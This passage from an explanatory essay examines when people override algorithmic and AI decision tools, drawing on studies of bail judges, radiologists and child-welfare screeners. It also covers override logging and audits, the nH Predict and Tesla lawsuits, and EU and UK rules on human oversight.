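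Lund University, which ran the MASAI trial, reports in *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method. The trial tested all of the method's features together, so it can't show which ones a hospital could safely leave out.

Radiologists might do better if they did not see the AI's results while reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the AI worked as an independent reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had found anything suspicious. The AI therefore could not influence the first reading, and radiologists could still reject its warnings. Hernström and colleagues report that detection rose by only 4–5% in two studies where AI replaced one of the two readers in a similar way. But the studies used different software,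 so a fair test would randomly assign radiologists using the same AI to see its results either during the reading or only afterwards.

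## Judges, caseworkers and risk scores

A judge's override is harder to check than a doctor's, which a hospital can often compare with a later scan or diagnosis. Once a judge detains a defendant, nobody can find out what he would have done if she had released him. Judges and caseworkers may also override a score they believe is accurate, because the law requires them to consider more than what will probably happen.

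### What the score predicts and what the official decides

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one before trial. The judge must choose between releasing him on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, and demanding cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, based partly on the county's resources and tolerance for risk. A judge who would tolerate more or less risk than the county does can therefore accept the scores and still reject the recommendation.

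A judge's legal duties may go beyond prediction. Suppose a score rates a 19-year-old thief as more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old one. The judge may accept the prediction and still give the younger man a shorter sentence because she thinks he is less to blame.

If a judge overrides a score because she thinks the prediction is wrong, researchers can test her judgment by comparing the later behaviour of the people she released with the likely behaviour of the people the score would have released. If she overrides it because a young man is less to blame, researchers can use his later behaviour to identify any harm that resulted from her leniency, but not to determine whether she was right to be lenient. That depends on whether the law permits her reason and whether she applies it to everyone in the same position.

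### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even comparing behaviour is hard. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and following the score would have meant releasing a different 80, including 10 whom she detained. Nobody knows how those 10 would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which outcomes anyone sees.

Researchers can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and this can make a study useless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. When they assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

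They narrowed this range by using the court's nearly random assignment of judges to people arrested at the same time and place. These judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them. If a judge released everyone below a certain risk score, the researchers could observe the misconduct rate for that whole group. Where no judge did, they estimated the rate by extending the trend across judges. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct by 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 13%, the trend suggests 14% for the whole group. An algorithm that released the whole group would have the same rate.

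Another solution is to randomise whether judges see the score, as researchers did in Dane County. Suppose judges see it in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and not in another 1,000. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, even though nobody knows that number. If judges release 700 well-behaved people with the score and 680 without it, showing the score has spared about 20 people unnecessary bail. If 110 of the people they release with the score get into trouble, against 100 without it, showing the score has also led to about 10 more mistaken releases. This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so judges must not tell defendants their scores.

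### Judges who override bail recommendations

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm set to the same release rate, because a strict judge could otherwise look more accurate only because she released fewer people.

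They estimated that 90% of the judges (with a standard error of 6 percentage points) did worse than the algorithm when using their discretion, and that the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested.

The paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. That figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, but the averages make it believable. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released got into trouble. The paper estimates that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. In 1,000 cases, that means 132 people getting into trouble under the judges and 147 if everyone went free. The 170 people whom the judges detained would then have added only 15, a rate of about 9%,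 which is lower than the rate among the people the judges released. However, the gap between 15.9% and 14.7% is small enough to be due to chance.

Bail law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might still be reluctant to jail a teenager. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for separate groups, by defendants' age, race and education and by the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The result also held when they counted only violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

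### What the better judges use

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others, and they used the information available to it in much the same way. To find out what else the judges used, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from that information alone. The better judges made more accurate decisions than the model of their group, which suggests that they were using helpful facts the algorithm didn't have. The other judges did worse than their model, so whatever else they used made their decisions less accurate.

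In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances when deciding whether to set monetary bail, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. Court records suggest that the less accurate judges were also less willing to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This evidence is only suggestive, because the judges who used better information may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

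A court would have difficulty letting only the better judges override the score. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably. Years of experience did not predict who they were, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. It may be more practical to teach all judges which facts are worth adding to the score. The judges in this city had little chance to learn such facts themselves, because they usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes.

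### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the Dane County trial, using a slightly updated version of the data from earlier work by Imai and colleagues. The table compares judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations, which researchers could calculate even when the judge did not see them.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
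| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Judges agreed with the score's recommendations slightly more often when they saw it, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Judges who saw the score still rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

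The trial had no group in which cases were decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well that would have worked. They still found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did. When they used Llama 3, a language model, to generate decisions from the same facts, those decisions were also harsher than the judges'.

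This result and the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested who was better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood. In cases that judges decided without the Dane County tool, the tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judges required it 25% of the time. A tool could rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes because its cut-off is too strict. In that case, the county could require unnecessary bail less often by moving the cut-off, without waiting for judges to override the tool.

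The judges' advantage also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Only about 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so if both kinds of mistake count equally, a rule that never required cash bail would probably do better than either the judges or the tool. For violent crime, judges clearly did better than the score alone only if a missed crime is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail. At higher ratios, which many people would choose, the data do not show which is better. These were also interim results, from about 40% of the trial's cases.

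### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests they had other aims. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

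An earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), shows that one of those aims was probably leniency toward young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so they got higher scores, but judges often spared them incarceration. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

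These overrides gave up some of the crime prevention the scores offered, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. But they fit a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency, so a rise in reoffending would not by itself show they were mistakes. If lawmakers agree with the judges, they could build that leniency into the recommendation. The treatment of young defendants would then depend less on which judge they got.

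Virginia's score also had limited power to improve sentencing. In the paper's *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac report that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the score would rank the first as riskier only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their more complex model, built with extra data, reached 59%. When reoffending is this hard to predict, even a judge who always follows the score will often be wrong about individuals.

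### When a recommendation protects the official

A judge may face public anger if she releases someone who then commits a murder, but not if she detains someone who would never have committed one. A recommendation can reduce this pressure because she can cite it if she is criticised. In Kentucky, adding bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Albright, an economist, estimates that recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, and suggests that they reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judge.

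The same pressure can make judges stricter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Fewer overrides may therefore mean that officials feel under pressure, rather than that they have learned when to trust the score.

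### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

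A software fault then fed some wrong information into the score calculation, often a zero where the true value was higher. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode wrong labels more often, even though each override needed approval.

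They did even better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations also supported their choices. After a social worker visited the family, the county offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

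The workers had heard the call, in which a neighbour or teacher might have described what was happening to the child that week, and they could look up the correct history in the county's records. The faulty calculation had neither source. Some of the missing facts were therefore like the professor's broken leg, but others were already on file. The workers had also learned to read those records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well, the same concern Bainbridge had about the successors of manual operators.

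The study does not prove that workers noticed which scores were wrong, because a worker who ignored the score and judged every call from the records would also seem to correct the errors. But workers did not ignore the score altogether. They investigated 58% of the calls that would have earned the mandatory label before the score existed, and 71% of such calls afterwards. The study also compares overrides mainly with the corrected score, so it is better evidence that people can catch a data fault than that they can out-predict a properly working model.

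### Do overrides widen racial disparities?

Overrides can widen a racial gap if officials are more lenient to one group, even when the score treats both groups alike. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants, a gap of 10 people. If judges release half of those recommended for detention in each group, they detain 15 Black and 10 white defendants, and the gap falls to 5. If they instead release 40% of the Black defendants and 60% of the white defendants recommended for detention, they detain 18 and 8, and the gap is 10 again.

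Several studies have found this kind of uneven leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores had no clear effect on racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants' sentences were about 27% longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score, or about 12% longer after the researchers adjusted for the guidelines' recommended sentence and the judge. Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. An earlier paper by Albright, as described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, gives two reasons for such a gap in Kentucky: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants.

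In other places, people have made the outcome fairer than the score alone would have. In a Pennsylvania study described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, child-welfare call screeners reduced the gap that an algorithm would have created between Black and white children. In Dane County, judges avoided some of the many unnecessary demands for cash bail that the score alone would have imposed on non-white people. About a third of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, after allowing for defendants' risk of misconduct. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so a court may not have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

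A court checking whether overrides are fair should count lenient and harsh overrides separately and compare people with the same score. Two groups can have the same overall override rate even if one receives mostly lenient overrides and the other mostly harsh ones. The comparison can still miss a bias in the score itself. Criminal records depend partly on where police patrol and whom they arrest, so two people with the same score may not pose the same risk.

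### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

An override can be correct and still fail if someone else acts on the original output. On 20 October 2025, an AI system that scans security cameras for guns flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding an empty crisp packet. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no gun and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him.

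Omnilert, which makes the system, said the process had worked as intended. The reviewers did catch the software's mistake quickly, but the arrangement as a whole did not work as intended, because the review was supposed to decide whether armed police came.

The system's weakness is that it sends an alert and its cancellation separately. If five people receive an alert, and each has a 95% chance of seeing the cancellation before acting, there is a 23% chance at least one will miss it. The school district could avoid this by alerting only the reviewers until they confirm a gun, but that would delay the response when the gun is real. If it has to alert everyone at once, it should send the cancellation to the same people and ask each of them to acknowledge it. Anyone about to call the police should have to check the alert's current status first, and if officers are already on their way, the reviewer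 needs a direct line to the dispatcher who sent them.

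## Recording overrides and assigning responsibility

Any organisation that lets people override a system needs a log that records, for every decision, the system's output, what the person saw, how much time they had, what they did, their reason and the outcome. In Baltimore County, for example, police handcuffed a student after reviewers had cancelled the alert. To find out why, an investigator has to know who saw the cancellation and when.

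A record of a decision should include the program's output, what the person saw and how long they had to respond. The output and the display can differ. If a program calculates a 55% chance of a fracture but the screen shows only "fracture", a doctor who accepts the answer can't tell that the program was unsure. Time matters because a caseworker with 40 seconds to read a file has little chance to disagree. Without these details, nobody may be able to judge the decision afterwards. Investigators of the BlueCruise crashes ran into this problem because both Fords had gaps in their data.

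People should write down their reasons for an override before they know the outcome, since hindsight can change what they remember. It helps to sort these reasons into a few standard categories. A caseworker might override a score because she knows a fact it leaves out, because she reads the same facts differently, or because the law requires her to consider more than risk. An auditor can check the first two kinds of override against the outcome, but an override on legal grounds needs a legal review. If nobody can observe the outcome, as with a detained defendant, the log should list it as unknown.

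An organisation can't tell from a log what people would have decided without the system. To find out, it could ask them for their answers before they see the system's output, as laboratory studies do, in a small random sample of cases.

### Auditing the decisions people followed

Reviewing only the overrides, which are few and easy to find, misses the errors staff make when they follow the system. Suppose staff make 10,000 decisions with a system's help and override it 600 times. Auditors check a sample of the overrides and find that 60% were right. They also check a sample of the 9,400 decisions in which staff followed the system, and find that 2% were wrong. If both samples are representative, staff were right in about 360 overrides and wrong in 240, and they were right to follow the system about 9,212 times and wrong to follow it 188 times.

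| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed it | 9,212 | 188 missed overrides |
| Staff overrode it | 240 harmful overrides | 360 useful overrides |

Staff caught 360 of the system's 548 errors, or about two-thirds. Their overrides raised the share of correct decisions to 95.7%, from the 94.5% the system would have achieved alone.

An auditor who checked only the overrides would find the 240 harmful ones but none of the 188 errors that staff missed. She also couldn't tell these staff from much less careful ones. Suppose staff at another office also made 600 overrides, 60% of them right, but 10% of the decisions in which they followed the system were wrong. They would have missed 940 errors and caught only 28% of the system's errors, yet an audit of overrides would give both offices the same result.

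The sample of followed decisions has to be large, because errors among them are rare. If auditors check 200 and find 4 errors, the true error rate is plausibly between about 0.5% and 5%, so staff may have caught anywhere from 43% to 87% of the system's errors. If they check 2,000 and find 40, the estimated share caught narrows to between 59% and 73%, ignoring any uncertainty about the overrides. Auditors can save effort by checking more of the cases where the system had low confidence, if they correct for this when estimating the totals. They should first judge each case without seeing the system's answer, because they may be as prone to automation bias as the staff.

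### How incentives distort the record

How often people override a system depends partly on what happens to them when they do. If following a recommendation takes one click and overriding it takes a page of justification and a supervisor's approval, busy staff will accept some recommendations they doubt, and the log will record these as agreement. Some staff may also override the system without the log showing it, by changing the information they enter until the system gives the answer they want.

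Targets can worsen both decisions and the record of them. Suppose managers in the earlier example limit overrides to 300. If staff give up half of their overrides at random, they avoid 120 harmful ones but lose 180 useful ones, so total errors rise by 60. Staff who know which of their overrides are weakest would do better. But someone who has used up her quota may follow a recommendation she is sure is wrong.

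Fear of blame also discourages people from overriding automated advice, because a worker who follows bad advice can cite it in her defence, as a judge can cite a bail recommendation. To reduce this fear, an employer can assess whether a decision was reasonable given what the person saw and the time they had, and treat careless agreement as seriously as a careless override. Keeping efforts to learn from mistakes separate from discipline also helps. In the United States, for example, pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them.

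### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth is partly about such incentives. It concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of six million others to estimate how much care they will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

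In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to deny care. Citing reporting by the news site STAT, they also allege that the company set a target of keeping stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so such a target would leave almost no room for overrides unless it applied to an average over many patients.

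UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors can deny cover, and that they do so without relying on the nH Predict program. Its care coordinators, who include nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care. They use the program to plan patients' discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. Even on this account, the program could affect who loses cover, because an earlier review gives the company an earlier chance to stop paying. Nobody has yet shown in court whether it did.

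The plaintiffs' best-known claim is that the program has a "90% error rate". They base it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that people appealed about 12% of the care requests that private Medicare plans denied in 2023. Suppose patients appeal 120 of 1,000 denials and win 108. The error rate could then be anywhere from 11%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99%, if they were all wrong. The complaint's claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal is even weaker, because its footnote cites a study of a different kind of insurance.

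No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven claims. The other two concern whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which stated that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care. The order left open whether the program made coverage decisions. It also cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the firm that developed it. Because naviHealth's staff began managing the care at the same time, the finding doesn't show that the program caused the rise.

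The case is still far from trial. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until the end of December 2026 to request a class action on behalf of all affected patients, and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. In September she told both sides to propose later deadlines, so these dates may move. By late October the court had not approved a class action. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit, in which the *Scheduling Order* (2026) allows arguments over a class action to run until April 2027.

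### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, courts and public benefits. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a button or something similar. The design must also help overseers understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias.

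A stricter rule, reprinted by the German firm DATUREX, applies to systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who knows the first one's answer may simply agree.

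Article 14 requires that people can override a system, but not that they do so when they should. An employer could therefore meet this requirement even if nobody ever used the override. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that setting clear standards for "effective" oversight remains hard. One possible standard is the share of the system's errors that staff catch, which an audit like the one above can estimate. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months, but it does not generally require the logs to show who overrode the system or why.

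The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since training about the bias did not reduce the number of events people missed in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on AI suppliers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An employer who gives each caseworker eighty files can cause the bias even when the system is carefully designed.

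None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety rules.

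### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for what a self-driving car does. It covers only cars that the government has authorised as able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching and ready to intervene. Someone using a Level 2 system such as BlueCruise is still the driver and is responsible for everything the car does.

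| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| The "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer | How the car drives, and honest safety information for the regulator |
| The "user-in-charge", a person in the car who could drive but isn't doing so | Being fit to drive, insurance, the car's condition, and driving once the time to answer a takeover request runs out |
| A licensed operator, when a journey has no user-in-charge | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems |

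Under an earlier law, the insurer pays anyone the car injures while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, but police cannot prosecute her. She loses this immunity if she lets a takeover request run out or takes control without a request. She can therefore be prosecuted like any other driver if she grabs the wheel needlessly and hits a cyclist, but not if she leaves the car alone and it hits the cyclist.

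The Act therefore gives her a legal reason not to override the car. That is sensible if the car drives better than she would, and the Act requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. But it could discourage her from braking for a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested these rules.

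### Blame without control

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argued that most evidence shows people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies make things worse, because they give officials and the public false confidence in flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors blame whoever was supposed to catch the mistakes. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

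Green's evidence is strong for tasks such as watching a system that rarely fails, but weaker for oversight in general. The call workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings, probably with good reason. These exceptions still support his proposal, because an agency can find out whether its staff resemble the call workers only by testing them.

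In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident despite having little control over the technology, and so protect the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

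The Tempe crash partly fits her description. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, so she bore some blame, but Uber had designed a job that few people could do well for long. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Some philosophers and lawyers reply that a human decision-maker has value even when she is no more accurate than the machine. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. Unlike a risk score, a judge could one day be a defendant. She can also listen to an argument that the rule is unfair in this case, and she has to justify her decision to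 a higher court.

This is a good reason to keep judges, even though most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied chose whom to release less accurately than the algorithm. But the argument only works if the person deciding has real authority. A caseworker who has a minute per file and risks dismissal for disagreeing can't listen or give reasons, so her signature adds neither accuracy nor accountability. The argument also has little to do with cars, because a person is needed to decide whether to brake for a lorry only if the person brakes better.

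### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

A jury can divide the blame between the person and the company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

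In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver, McGee, 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million for its share of the plaintiffs' $129 million in losses. Tesla had argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to warn him or brake for obstacles. Both accounts could be true, since drivers may not realise that pressing the accelerator can stop the car from braking.

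The trial also showed why it matters who holds the log. The Washington Post reported that Tesla said it could not find key data from the crash, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

Tesla has appealed, and the case was still before the appeal court in November 2026. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence that the car was defective and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Three state attorneys general have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation.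 That reduction would bring them to about $130 million, based on the figures in 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek.

The dispute over principle is whether a carmaker must design for inattentive drivers. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports a manufacturers' association's argument that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. That argument would be stronger if inattention were rare or hard to predict, but researchers have known for decades that people watch reliable systems badly, so a company that depends on a driver's attention can foresee many lapses. Still, a company can reasonably say that a driver who takes his eyes off the road while pressing the accelerator deserves much of the blame, and the jury gave McGee two-thirds of it.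 One verdict is also a poor guide to the next, since two Californian juries found in Tesla's favour in trials over Autopilot in 2023.

### How jurors judge radiologists

Experiments can show how an override affects blame. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version, but the AI's role varied. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care.

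| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| He used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it and he disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Wrongly overriding the AI therefore attracted more blame than making the same mistake without AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not clearly reduce blame, since the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when she thinks they are false.

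An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, suggests that people's judgement of a doctor also depends on what the AI advised. About 2,000 adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, they judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it, but rejecting an unusual recommendation gave the doctor no similar advantage.

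Participants in both experiments read short descriptions without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case, so real juries may decide differently. But like the participants, real jurors would see only an override that had gone wrong, and none of the false alarms the radiologist had correctly dismissed. In Bernstein and colleagues' brain-bleed case, participants were more lenient when they learned that half of the AI's warnings were false. A hospital that had logged its radiologists' overrides and the patients' later diagnoses could tell a jury how often its own system's warnings were false.
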